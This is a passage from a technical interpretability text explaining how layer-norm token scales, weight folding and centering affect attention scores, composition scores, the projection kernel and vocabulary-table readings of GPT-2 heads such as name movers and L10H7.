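| Average scale of 2 | 0.73 × 6 = 4.4 | 0.27 × 3 = 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Actual scales | 0.12 × 4 = 0.5 | 0.88 × 6 = 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Actual scales, σ(query) = 4 | 0.27 × 4 = 1.1 | 0.73 × 6 = 4.4 | 5.5 |

With an average scale, 84% of the output seems to come from A, but in the model 92% comes from B. The length of the head's output is fairly close in both cases, so someone who checked only that could miss the error.

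The query's scale affects the output only through the attention weights, but a key's scale also affects the value, because the same residual vector supplies both the key and the value. For a positive reading like B's, a larger σ(B) lowers the attention to B and shrinks the vector the head copies from it. For a negative reading, a larger scale raises the attention but still shrinks the copied vector.

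### How an unread write can flatten attention

For σ(query) to double while the raw readings stay the same, an earlier layer must add something to the query's residual vector that the head does not read. If the whole vector doubled instead, the raw readings would double too, and the scores wouldn't change.

A head has plenty of room for such additions. In GPT-2 small, the query, key and value matrices of one head have 64 rows each, so together they read at most 192 of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. A vector w in the remaining 576 or more dimensions has no effect on the raw readings. Unless w points along the all-ones direction, which layer norm removes, it still counts toward the token scale:

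σ(x + w)² = σ(x)² + σ(w)² + 2 cov(x, w),

where cov(x, w) is the average product of the two vectors' entries after subtracting their means. If x and w are orthogonal after centering, the last term is zero. A write with σ(w) = √12, or about 3.5, then raises σ(query) from 2 to 4 and cuts the attention to B from 88% to 73%. The other heads in the layer divide by the same σ, so their QK terms shrink by half as well, unless they read w.

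A write orthogonal to x raises σ by 41% if it is as long as x, but by only 0.5% if it is one tenth as long. Covariance between the write and x can increase or reverse this effect. For example, a write that cancels part of x that the head doesn't read lowers σ and sharpens the attention.

Menary and colleagues call this interference between subspaces. In their example, a residual vector is the sum of three parts that encode a token's position, its type and the type of the previous token. A linear map can pick out the position part, but normalization still divides that part by the length of the whole vector. To prevent interference entirely, the parts must be orthogonal and each must have a constant length.

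They trained a small model to do addition and measured the lengths of the vectors that its heads attended to, leaving out the token that starts every sequence. About 90% fell within 20% of the median, so the lengths were roughly constant. They then added random noise to the lengths of the queries and keys. At a noise level of 11%, 1% of the sharply focused attention patterns switched to a different token. Two variants of the model reached that rate at noise levels of 7.5% and 5.5%. Noise of only 1% on queries, keys and values in all layers lowered accuracy by 10% or more. When they restricted the noise to queries and keys, most of the damage at low noise came from heads with spread-out attention.

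The experiment measures how sensitive the model is to changes in length, but not whether unread writes cause such changes in practice. Menary and colleagues say that they did not observe interference directly. Their noise was also independent at each position, whereas a real write could raise the scale of many tokens together, which would not change the order of the keys.

### Can every key receive the highest score?

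The division also has a benefit for the head, according to the convex-hull argument of Brody and colleagues. Four vectors in a plane illustrate it:

(3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, −3) and (1, 1).

The vector (1, 1) lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. Even the query (1, 1), which points straight at it, gives it a score of only 2, while (3, 0) and (0, 3) each score 3. RMSNorm turns the four vectors into approximately (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The same query now gives (1, 1) the highest score, 2, and the next highest score is 1.41. The learned γ and β, which Brody and colleagues omit, don't affect the argument, because scaling each coordinate by a nonzero factor and shifting all the points equally cannot move a corner of the convex hull to the inside.

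Their theorem applies to the vectors that enter the attention layer, but a head multiplies those vectors by its key matrix before scoring them. Suppose a head reads only the first coordinate, so its keys are 1.41, 0, −1 and 1. A positive query scores 1.41 highest and a negative one scores −1 highest, so (1, 1), whose key is 1, can never get the highest score, even though all four normalized vectors have the same length. In general, when a matrix projects vectors on a sphere onto fewer dimensions, some can land inside the convex hull of the others.

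Brody and colleagues' experiment with a four-layer model has the same limit. They checked the inputs to each attention layer rather than the individual heads' keys, so the absence of unselectable vectors follows from the geometry of the sphere and doesn't show what happens inside a head. Their model was also very narrow. In a GPT-2 head, where keys have 64 entries, the division probably makes little difference to which keys can get the highest attention score, unless the keys vary in only a few directions.

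Being able to come first for some query is also a much weaker property than coming first for the query at hand, so Brody and colleagues' result doesn't support a ranking based on raw readings. In the two-key example, either key could come first for a suitable query.

They also found a use for the mean subtraction. A head can attend to all tokens equally by pointing its queries along the all-ones direction, where normalized vectors have no component. When they trained a one-layer model to find the most frequent token in a sequence, it learned to point its queries this way. Without the mean subtraction, the model needed three times as many steps. Folding accounts for this effect exactly, because centering removes the all-ones direction from the QK matrix.

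### When raw readings give the right order

Suppose that A has a higher raw QK reading than B, and that the head has no key-only term. A also has the higher score in each of these cases:

- The two keys have the same scale.
- A's reading is positive and B's is negative, whatever their scales.
- Both readings are positive, and A's is larger by a factor of more than σ(A)/σ(B).
- Both readings are negative, and B's is larger in size by a factor of more than σ(B)/σ(A).

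The query's scale doesn't affect any of them. A rough bound on the keys' scales is often enough. If every scale is within 20% of the median, two scales differ by at most a factor of 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, so a positive reading more than 1.5 times as large as another will remain larger after the division. The example doesn't meet this condition because its scales differ by a factor of 3.

If the score has a key-only term, the researcher also has to divide that term's readings by the keys' scales. If both terms then favor A, A has the higher score at any query scale. If they favor different keys, the order depends on σ(query), which the researcher has to get by running the model. With rotary encoding, the researcher has to use the QK matrix for the relevant distance. If a model with rotary encoding also has biases, the query-only term and the constant can affect the order too.

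Ranking the keys correctly does not guarantee a correct attention pattern. If both keys in the example had a scale of 1, A would get more attention for every query, but its share would be 88% with σ(query) = 2 and only 55% with σ(query) = 20.

An approximate scale can be good enough if it is accurate for the keys that receive most of the attention. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) relies on this in GPT-2 small's first layer, where most heads attend mainly to the previous 50 tokens. For the part of the score that depends on the token, the method computes each key's scale as if the token were at the query's position. This works well for nearby tokens because the length of the position vectors changes slowly. The errors are larger for distant tokens, which most of these heads largely ignore.

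## Composition scores between heads before and after folding

A head can use the output of heads in earlier layers, because they write to the residual stream it reads from. Elhage and colleagues proposed finding pairs of heads that interact this way from the weights alone, using a composition score that measures how well one head's writing matrix matches another's reading matrix. The score depends on the sizes of the matrix entries, so folding can change it even though the model's outputs stay the same. In GPT-2 small, folding and centering replace most of the highest-ranked pairs.

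### The composition score

In this section, the earlier head is the writer and the later head is the reader. The writer adds its OV matrix times a weighted average of normalized vectors to the residual stream, and the reader can use the result in its keys, queries or values. Substituting the writer's output into the reader's equations gives one matrix product for each use.

| Where the writer's output goes | Product |
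|---|---|
| The reader's keys | W_QK(reader) W_OV(writer) |
| The reader's queries | W_QK(reader)ᵀ W_OV(writer) |
| The reader's values | W_OV(reader) W_OV(writer) |

The composition score is the size of the product relative to the sizes of its two factors:

CS(R, W) = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where R is the reader's matrix, W is the writer's, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 if the reader ignores everything the writer writes, and it can't exceed 1. Multiplying either matrix by a number has no effect on it.

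In a two-dimensional example, the reader's matrix is diag(3, 1), the 2 × 2 matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The reader therefore reads the first direction three times as strongly as the second. Writer A has the same matrix, and writer B has diag(1, 3).

- For A, the product is diag(9, 1), with norm √82. Each factor has norm √10, so the score is √82/10 = 0.91.
- For B, the product is diag(3, 3), with norm √18, so the score is 0.42.

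Both writers use both directions, but A writes most strongly where the reader reads most strongly. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) shows that, in general, the squared score is a weighted average of cos² θ over all pairs of one reading direction and one writing direction, where θ is the angle between them. The directions come from the singular value decomposition of each matrix. To get a pair's weight, take each direction's share of its matrix's total squared strength and multiply the two shares.

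### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that a few strong directions can dominate the composition score and hide how much two heads' subspaces overlap. Their alternative ignores strength. The output matrix of a GPT-2 head can write to a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream, and its query, key and value matrices each read from one. If the columns of U and U′ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two such subspaces, the projection kernel is

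PK = ‖Uᵀ U′‖² = Σ_i cos² θ_i,

where the θ_i are the principal angles, found by matching the closest pair of directions first, then the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on. For GPT-2 small the kernel runs from 0, when the subspaces are perpendicular, to 64, when they coincide. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces would score about 64²/768 = 5.3.

If the writer and reader each use one line in a plane, with the writer along (1, 0) and the reader along (1, 1), the angle between them is 45 degrees and the kernel is 0.5. The composition score of this pair is cos 45° = 0.71, the square root of the kernel. This relation no longer holds when a head uses several directions with unequal strengths. The kernel is 2 for both writers A and B above, because every matrix in that example reaches the whole plane.

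The measures also use different matrices. The composition score for queries uses the reading head's whole QK matrix, so it weights each query direction by how strongly the key side responds to it, while the kernel uses only the query weights.

### How folding changes each measure

Folding multiplies an OV matrix by γ on its input side and a QK matrix by γ on both sides. For example, if γ = (1, 2) and the writers stay fixed, the reader diag(3, 1) becomes diag(3, 2) if it is an OV matrix and diag(3, 4) if it is a QK matrix. This example leaves out centering, which would remove one of the two dimensions.

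| Reader | Score with A | Score with B |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Folded, as an OV matrix | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Folded, as a QK matrix | 0.62 | 0.78 |

In the QK case, folding reverses the order of the two writers. The kernel is still 2 for both.

Folding can still change the kernel. In the example with two lines, the reading direction (1, 1) becomes (1, 2), and the kernel falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The kernel can stay the same only if γ happens not to turn the subspaces relative to each other. Centering can change the kernel by at most 1/64 for each subspace centered, because removing the all-ones component from a 64-dimensional subspace leaves at least 63 of its dimensions unchanged. The composition score has no comparable limit. If a matrix has much of its weight along the all-ones direction, centering it can change most of the score.

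### The comparison on GPT-2 small

Yamagiwa and colleagues computed both measures for GPT-2 small, once from OpenAI's original weights and once after folding and centering. They ranked every pair of an earlier and a later head and drew the top 20 as edges in a graph, separately for queries, keys and values. The table shows how many edges appear in both versions.

| Reader's input | Composition score | Projection kernel |
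|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Keys | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Values | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Total | 16 of 60 | 57 of 60 |

After preprocessing, many pairs of heads had high composition scores for both queries and keys, which had been less common. High scores between distant layers, originally found only for values, also appeared for queries and keys.

They then correlated the original and preprocessed scores over all 10,296 pairs of heads, for all 16 combinations of query, key, value and output weights. The kernel's correlations averaged 0.989. The composition score's lowest correlation was 0.546, for the earlier head's key weights against the later head's output weights. This combination doesn't correspond to one head reading what another wrote, so the low correlation shows how sensitive the score is to preprocessing but doesn't measure the damage to any actual connection.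 The edge counts are better evidence of that damage.

Both measures changed more for comparisons between query and key weights than for comparisons between value and output weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues don't explain this difference, and they note that queries, keys and values all go through the same folding. The two-dimensional example suggests a partial explanation for the composition score, because its QK matrices contain γ twice and its OV matrices only once. That can't be the whole reason, because the kernel also changed more for queries and keys, even though it uses each weight matrix separately and γ therefore enters each reading matrix only once.

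Yamagiwa and colleagues loaded the processed weights with TransformerLens 2.16.1. They report that version 4.0.0 removed the old loader in September 2026, so a composition score computed with the current default settings uses the original weights.

### Why a stable score can still be wrong

A measure that gave every pair of heads the same number would be unchanged by folding but useless. The kernel is stable largely because it discards the singular values, which contain information about the model. If a head reads one direction a hundred times as strongly as another, both count equally in the kernel.

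That the composition score changes under folding is also a poor argument against it. Folding removes the arbitrary split between γ and the original weights, so a measure that depends on strength should change. Both the composition score and the kernel depend on that split before folding but not after. With GPT-2's trained parameters, folding changes the kernel only slightly, but it could change the kernel a lot in another model with identical outputs.

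Yamagiwa and colleagues also object that inserting an invertible matrix A and its inverse between reader and writer changes the composition score, because RA and A⁻¹W have different norms from R and W, even though the product RW is unchanged. This objection is weaker for a model with layer norm, because an arbitrary A would change the lengths of residual vectors and therefore the token scales, which would make it a different model. A rotation that keeps the all-ones direction fixed preserves both the token scales and the composition score of folded weights. Like the composition score, the kernel isn't invariant under an arbitrary A.

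Their stronger evidence comes from heads with known functions. Earlier research had identified the heads GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right name. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the missing last word is "Mary". Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled 36 of the model's 144 heads based on that work and their own tests, then checked whether high-scoring pairs of heads contained them. Their measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one. The kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The kernel also did better on average in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190).

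However, the GPT-2 test used the original weights. A composition score that barely beats chance in that test might do better after folding, which replaces 44 of its top 60 edges. For values, three other similarity measures beat the kernel. The test measures only how well a score finds heads that matter for one kind of sentence, so a pair of heads that serves another purpose counts as a mistake.

### A map of head pairs from folded weights

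Wang computes the composition score, under the name "coupling coefficient", entirely from folded and centered weights. Centering the writer leaves the product RW unchanged, because the folded reader already maps the all-ones direction to zero. But it reduces ‖W‖ in the denominator, so the part of W that writes along the all-ones direction, which no later head could receive, no longer lowers the score.

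The map covers heads, MLP neurons and embeddings in seven models. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which the writer is in an earlier layer than the reader, and each pair has three scores. Wang compares each score with the score expected after randomly rotating one head's weights. The expected squared score is then exactly 1/d, so a typical chance score is about 0.036 for d = 768, and an exact formula gives the variance. For keys, 55% of the pairs score at least two standard deviations above chance and 34% at least two below. For values, 25% are above and 65% below. In a randomly initialized model only about 2% lie on either side, so training produces nearly all of this structure.

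Scores above chance are therefore too common to pick out particular connections. Wang instead compares each pair with other pairs of the same kind that are the same number of layers apart, and keeps 1,051 of the 28,512 scores as edges in a graph. A standard clustering algorithm, which groups heads with many edges among them, divides the graph into five communities.

One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's main induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. To do this, its keys read the output of an earlier "previous-token" head, which records the preceding token at each position. In Wang's map, the known previous-token head in layer 4 (head 11) ranks first among the heads that write into the keys of each of the five induction heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found strong links from this head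 to induction heads using the kernel on the original weights, so the connection doesn't depend on one choice of score.

Wang then tested whether the community of heads contributes to copying, the function expected from its members. Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model that can copy predicts the second half much better than the first, so the difference in loss between the halves measures this ability. Wang replaced the averaged value vector of each chosen head with its mean over a sample of text and recorded how much of the difference disappeared. The controls were random sets with as many heads in each layer as the community.

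| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads only | Community without them | Whole community | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% |

A value above 100% means that the model predicted the copy worse than the original. The paper's main text gives 1.9% for the GPT-2 small control, a difference too small to matter. The results for GPT-2 small and medium are convincing evidence that the map found heads that copying depends on, including many that a search for induction heads alone would miss. The GPT-Neo result is not convincing, because intervening on random heads from the same layers did almost as much damage. In GPT-2 large, the community is so big that the controls also destroy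 a fifth of the copying ability.

### What the two studies leave open

The studies differ in several ways besides whether the weights were folded, so they can't establish that the composition score fails on original weights and works on folded ones.

| | Yamagiwa and colleagues | Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the main analysis | Original | Folded and centered |
| Preferred measure | Projection kernel | Composition score |
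| Choice of edges | Top 20 for each input | Pairs far above others of their kind |
| Main test | Finding labelled heads | Ablating a community |

Wang's selection rule could account for part of the success. It compares pairs of heads only with other pairs at the same distance, which removes trends across layers like those Yamagiwa and colleagues found in the norms of GPT-2's matrices. Induction may also be an easier target than the name-completion task. A fair comparison would compute both measures from the same folded weights, select edges by the same rule, and run both tests on each measure.

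Neither measure is probably right for every purpose. Two heads that share an entire 64-dimensional subspace, with equal strength in every direction, get the highest possible kernel, 64, but a composition score of 1/8. Two heads that share one dominant direction can have a composition score near 1 and a kernel near 1 out of 64. The composition score is the better guide if heads pass information through a few strong directions, and the kernel is better if they pass on a broad range of information.

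### Does the token scale change the ranking of writers?

Folding leaves 1/σ(x) out of the matrices, so every composition score omits it too. Wang argues that this doesn't affect how the heads writing to a given later head rank against each other, because σ(x) is a single number that rescales everything the later head receives.

At one position, the token's normalization scale doesn't change which writer contributes more to the reader's attention score. Suppose writers A and B both add to the residual vector of the same token, and their raw contributions to the score are 6 and 4. Dividing by a token scale of 2 makes them 3 and 2, and dividing by a scale of 4 makes them 1.5 and 1. A's contribution is larger at any scale because both contributions are parts of the same vector and are divided by the same number.

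Wang's argument fails when the heads write at different positions. If A writes at a token with a scale of 3 and B at a token with a scale of 1, their contributions are 2 and 4, so B contributes more. Keys with different scales change order in the same way in the two-key example. An average over a whole text can also misrank the writers if one of them is active mainly at tokens with large scales. The argument therefore holds only for a fixed position and a fixed reader, and it can't be used to predict which token the reader will attend to.

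Even at one position, the composition score doesn't rank actual contributions. It divides by the size of the writing head's matrix, so a weak head can score as high as a strong one. The size of a real contribution also depends on which positions the writing head attended to and on the token scales there. Wang acknowledges a version of this limit, describing the map as showing potential connections rather than what heads pass on for a given input.

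The composition score uses only the weight matrices, so it also omits the biases. The key-only term depends on a single direction, to which the composition score gives no extra weight. An earlier head can raise this term by writing along that direction, and so draw attention to a token from every query.

When information passes through three heads in turn, each head divides what it reads by the token scale at its own layer and source position. Wang notes that the resulting uncertainty multiplies with every step, so the strength of a longer path is less certain. If each scale is within 20% of its typical value, one step can be off by a factor between 0.83 and 1.25. Over three steps the range is 0.58 to 1.95, so the same path could be more than three times as strong on one input as on another.

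### Directions and the normalization that preserves them

Some analyses need only directions. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) study the image side of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They split each head's OV matrix into pairs of singular vectors, one for a direction the head reads and one for a direction it writes, and describe each direction as a combination of short text phrases. For one head in the last layer, the phrases for the strongest writing direction are "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds".

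They fold γ and β into the weights and center them, but omit the division by σ(x) because it "does not affect the direction of the input vectors". This is exactly right for a single vector, since x/σ(x) points the same way as x after centering. The omission also can't affect the singular vectors, which come from the folded matrix and would be the same if the whole matrix were multiplied by any positive number. The folded weights can therefore safely be used to find which directions a head reads most strongly, what it writes in response, and whether a token's vector contains more of one reading direction than of another.

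The argument can fail for a sum over tokens, because dividing each vector by its own token scale preserves that vector's direction but can change the direction of the sum. Suppose a head gives two image patches equal attention, and its OV matrix turns their residual vectors into (6, 0) and (0, 6). Without the division, the head writes (3, 3), an equal mixture. If the patches have token scales of 3 and 1, it writes (1, 3) instead. Gentile and colleagues caution that a writing direction's real contribution also depends on the attention scores and on how well the input matches the reading direction, and this example shows that it depends on the token scale too.

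To match a singular vector with text, they later pass it through CLIP's final layer norm as if it were the whole residual vector. This step is more delicate because the layer norm adds β after the division. The model adds β once to the entire normalized stream, but here all of β is added to each singular vector, which can change the vector's direction. They then subtract the average image embedding, which may remove some of the effect.

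The study also edits the model, for example by setting singular values to zero when a language model judges their phrases to be about backgrounds or locations. The edited network still runs its real layer norms, so its outputs involve no approximation. But removing what a head writes also changes σ(x) in later layers, which rescales everything else in the stream. An edit aimed at one concept can therefore slightly strengthen or weaken the others.

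## Reading heads through token embeddings, in the first layer and in later layers

In GPT-2's first attention layer, researchers can compute every token scale σ(x) from the weights, because no head or MLP has written to the residual stream yet. In later layers, the scale depends on the text. To read a later head from its weights, researchers therefore replace the residual vector with a stand-in that usually depends mostly or entirely on the token. Whether the missing scale then matters depends on which entries of the resulting tables they compare.

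### Computing the first layer's scales

The first attention layer of GPT-2 small reads x = E_t + P_i, where E_t is the embedding of token t and P_i is the vector for position i. If both are centered, the length of x is √d σ(x), so

σ(E_t + P_i)² = (|E_t|² + |P_i|² + 2 E_t · P_i) / d.

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and 1,024 positions, so there are about 51 million possible scales, one for each combination of token and position. A computer can calculate them all without processing any text. With these scales, the folded weights give the exact attention score for any two tokens at any two positions, including the key-only term.

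*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* reports that the length of x varies by about 20% in either direction from token to token at a fixed position, and that it changes slowly with position for a fixed token. The slow change is partly because the position vectors are nearly perpendicular to the token embeddings. The cosine between them stays below 0.15, and a cosine of 0.15 would lengthen x by at most about 7%.

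Some models don't add a position vector. T5 and ALiBi, for example, shift each attention score by an amount that depends on the distance between the tokens. Their first layer reads the token embedding alone, so each vocabulary entry has one scale. The same is true of rotary models, although their QK matrix changes with distance.

### Separating token from position

Knowing the scale exactly doesn't separate the effect of a token from the effect of its position, because both determine the number that divides the key. The study of context-sensitive neurons needed that separation, so it approximated the key of token t at position i, as seen from a query at position n, by a sum of two parts:

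k ≈ W̃_K (E_t + P_n) / σ(E_t + P_n) + W̃_K (P_i − P_n) / s_i, with s_i = √((|P_i|² + C²) / d).

C is the midpoint of the range of embedding lengths. For a given query position, the first part depends only on the token and the second only on the key's position. When i = n, the second part is zero and the formula is exact. For a nearby key, s_i may be wrong by around 20%, but the error in the score is small because s_i divides a small difference between two position vectors.

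The softmax turns this sum into a product, so each attention weight is proportional to a position factor times a token factor. The position factors, rescaled to sum to one, show where the head would attend if every token were the same. Some first-layer heads attend mostly to nearby positions, some attend almost evenly, and others have attention that declines slowly with distance.

The study compared the approximate and true attention patterns of six slowly declining heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) on 100 random texts from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. It measured the gap by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. The typical distance was 0.05, so the approximation misplaced about 5% of the attention. For example, the distance is 0.05 when the true weights are 0.60 and 0.40 and the approximate weights are 0.55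 and 0.45.

### From the first attention layer to its neurons

The first layer's values need no approximation of the scale. The vector that a head copies from token t at position i is

W̃_OV (E_t + P_i) / σ(E_t + P_i),

before the attention weight multiplies it. Taking the dot product with an MLP neuron's input weights shows how strongly that token pushes the neuron up or down. An error in the attention pattern can change the total push by at most the total variation distance times the range of the individual pushes. If tokens push a neuron by between −2 and 3, misplacing 5% of the attention changes the total by no more than 0.05 × 5 = 0.25.

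However, the layer norm before the first layer's MLP comes after the attention heads have written to the stream, so its scale depends on the surrounding text. From this point on, scales can't be calculated exactly from the embeddings of the current token and position. The study approximated this layer norm's scale as a function of the current token and position, on the grounds that it varies little once those two are fixed.

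The softmax's denominator also depends on the text, but it is fairly stable for these six heads because they average over many tokens and their scores depend only weakly on which tokens those are. If the tokens were independent draws from one distribution, the variation would depend on the sum of the squared position factors. This sum is 0.002 for a head that attends evenly to 500 positions and 0.5 for one that attends evenly to two. The study took the denominators from a single calibration text, with "the" as the current token halfway through GPT-2's context window, and computed the rest from the weights.

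This was enough to find more than 100 neurons that respond to the kind of text in the surrounding context. Neuron 704 responds to British and Commonwealth English. "UK", "favour" and "centre" increase its activation, while "favor", "color" and "Texas" decrease it. The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so recording activations on that text would not have revealed it. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious writing or program code.

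On 1,000 texts, the estimated pushes had a median correlation of 0.9485 with the true ones, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 0.1426. Unexplained variance counts it as an error if the estimates are all too large or too small by the same factor, which correlation ignores. A wrong softmax denominator introduces such a factor for a head. In a Bible passage with an unusual proportion of common words such as "the" and "of", the method consistently underestimated the push on a neuron that responds to religious text. The method is therefore better at identifying what a neuron responds to than at predicting how strongly it responds to an unusual text.

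### Why later scales depend on the text

Counting from zero, as GPT-2 researchers usually do, a head in layer 10 reads the sum of two embeddings, 120 head outputs and 10 MLP outputs, along with some constant biases. The earlier formula for the scale of a sum of two vectors extends to all of these terms, c_1, c_2 and so on:

σ(x)² = Σ_a Σ_b cov(c_a, c_b).

Every pair of terms contributes to the scale. A head's output depends on which tokens it attended to, and an MLP's output depends on the outputs of the heads before it. The same token at the same position can therefore have different scales in two texts, so a table indexed by token and position can't give the right value for both. The first position is a special case because its residual vector is far longer than those at other positions.

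Suppose the part of a residual vector that depends only on the token has a standard deviation of 6. In one text, the other components add an orthogonal vector with a standard deviation of 8, so layer normalization divides the sum by √(36 + 64) = 10. In another text, they add one with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the divisor is 6.5. A researcher who normalizes the token's part by itself divides by 6. The token's part that reaches the head is 60% as large as the researcher's version in the first text and 92% as large in the second.

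### Do name-mover heads copy names?

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small solves the name-completion task, in which the sentence about Mary and John should end with "Mary". Three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they called name movers, attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and raise its logit. To find out whether these heads copy names in general, they computed a copy score for each one:

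1. Take the residual vector at a name's position after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix, as if the head attended only to that name.
3. Use the final layer norm and the unembedding to turn the result into logits.
4. Check whether the name has one of the five highest logits.

All three name movers passed this check on more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The stand-in includes the output of the first attention layer, so it contains a little context, but it omits everything the next eight or nine layers add.

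Those omissions could change the vector's direction and therefore the score, but the token scale cannot change either. If the stand-in were ten times as long, the OV matrix's output would also be ten times as long, and the final layer norm would divide it by a scale ten times as large, leaving the logits unchanged. This holds as long as the test leaves out the head's value bias, which would not grow with the input. The test also needs the folded OV matrix, because the input is a residual vector.

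In the test, the final layer norm also removes the strength of the head's output, because it rescales that output alone to a standard length. Two heads that write in the same direction get the same copy score even if one writes a hundred times as strongly. In the real model, the final layer norm instead divides the head's output by the scale of a much larger sum that includes it. The 95% figure is therefore good evidence about which token a name mover favors, but not about how much it raises that token's logit.

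Wang and colleagues measured strength separately, using the heads' outputs on real sentences. They took the dot product of each output with a name's unembedding vector and compared it with the head's attention to that name. The correlation was above 0.81 over 500 samples. These outputs already include the division by the source token's scale, but the dot products omit the division in the final layer norm. That division affects both names in a sentence equally but can differ between sentences, which could distort the correlation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and report that approximating the final layer norm gave similar results.

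The equations in their appendix on GPT-2's architecture could mislead anyone reimplementing the analysis. The formula for attention applies the QK matrix directly to the residual vectors, without normalizing them first. The formula for a head's output puts the layer norm after the OV matrix instead of before it, which would give every head's output the same length before the learned scaling.

### Columns and rows in the tables for L10H7

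Two other heads work against the name movers by lowering the logit of a name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix, these heads had copy scores of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7), on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components make the model favor "love" as the next word. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

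They read both of the head's matrices over the whole vocabulary. For the source token, they used the output of the first MLP with attention switched off, which depends only on the token. They call this the effective embedding. It is a reasonable choice for GPT-2 small, because removing the original embedding from the stream right after the first MLP changed the average loss only from 3.047 to 3.044, a slight improvement. Writing m_t for the effective embedding of token t and u_s for the unembedding vector of token s, the entries of the two tables are

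OV table: u_sᵀ W̃_OV m_t,

QK table: u_sᵀ W̃_QK m_t.

In both tables, each column stands for a token t that the head might attend to. Row s of the OV table gives the effect of attending to t on the logit of s. Row s of the QK table gives the attention score for t when the model is predicting s at the query's position. If the head suppresses copying, the entries where s = t should be strongly negative in the OV table and high in the QK table.

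The source token's scale divides every entry in its column. A table for two tokens shows how this affects comparisons along rows and down columns. The numbers can be attention scores in the QK table, or the size of the reduction in a logit in the OV table.

| | "love", undivided | "war", undivided | "love", divided by 2 | "war", divided by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row for "love" | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
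| Row for "war" | 2 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

In each column, the matching token has the largest number both before and after the division, but in the row for "love" it has the largest number only before the division.

The OV test ranks entries within each column. For 84.70% of tokens, the matching entry was among the 10 most negative in its column, and for 98.86% it was in the lowest 5%. McDougall and colleagues computed these figures "ignoring layernorm scaling", but any positive scale for each source token would give the same figures. Comparing columns to find which tokens the head suppresses most strongly would require the scales. In the example, the head suppresses "love" more than "war" before the division and less afterwards.

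The QK test compares keys within each row, so the scales of the keys matter. McDougall and colleagues therefore rescaled every query and key stand-in to length √d, the length that layer norm would give it. The matching key then had the highest score in 95.72% of rows. They left out the query and key biases because including them hardly changed the ranks. Without a query bias, the query's scale cannot change the order within a row.

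GPT-2 ties its embedding and unembedding weights, so a head that only matched similar vectors might do well on this test. A control used effective embeddings on the query side too, and the matching keys ranked much lower. L10H7 therefore matches a token to a prediction of that token, rather than to another copy of it.

### How well the tables match real text

Rescaling the stand-ins to the same length is better than leaving them at their original lengths, but in layer 10 the model divides by the scale of the entire residual vector, including everything that other components wrote in that text. Suppose the matching key scores 8 in the table and another key scores 6. If the heads receive 60% of the first key's stand-in and 92% of the second's, as in the earlier example, those parts contribute 4.8 and 5.5, and the order changes. The 95.72% figure counts ranks, not margins, so we can't tell from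 it how many matching keys would stay ahead. However, the matching key had to beat more than 50,000 others in the table, and a real text has at most 1,024 positions.

A vocabulary table also gives every occurrence of a token the same score. In the model, two occurrences can have different scores because context can change both their vectors and the scales that divide those vectors.

McDougall and colleagues checked the OV reading on pairs of tokens from OpenWebText where the head's attention was above 10%. The attended token was among the 10 most suppressed in 78.24% of pairs, close to the 84.70% from the table. The QK reading did less well. They tested it on the 5% of cases where L10H7 was most useful, using the two tokens it attended to most in each, excluding the start token. When they kept only the part of the key input that pointed along the effective embedding, attention to these tokens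 fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The median drop was 0.06 when they instead used the residual vector from a run in which every head could attend only to the start token and the current token. Keeping only the part of the query that pointed along the unembedding vector also lowered attention considerably in many cases. These experiments do not separate the effects of missing content and wrong scale.

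In another experiment, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the whole attention pattern, keeping only the query's component along the unembedding vector of each key token. This recovered 25% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The figure rose to 61% when they counted related words as matches and fitted a multiplier and an offset for each key token. The multipliers could correct for typical token scales, but they could also compensate for other errors in the stand-ins. The broader matching rule may also account for some of the increase.

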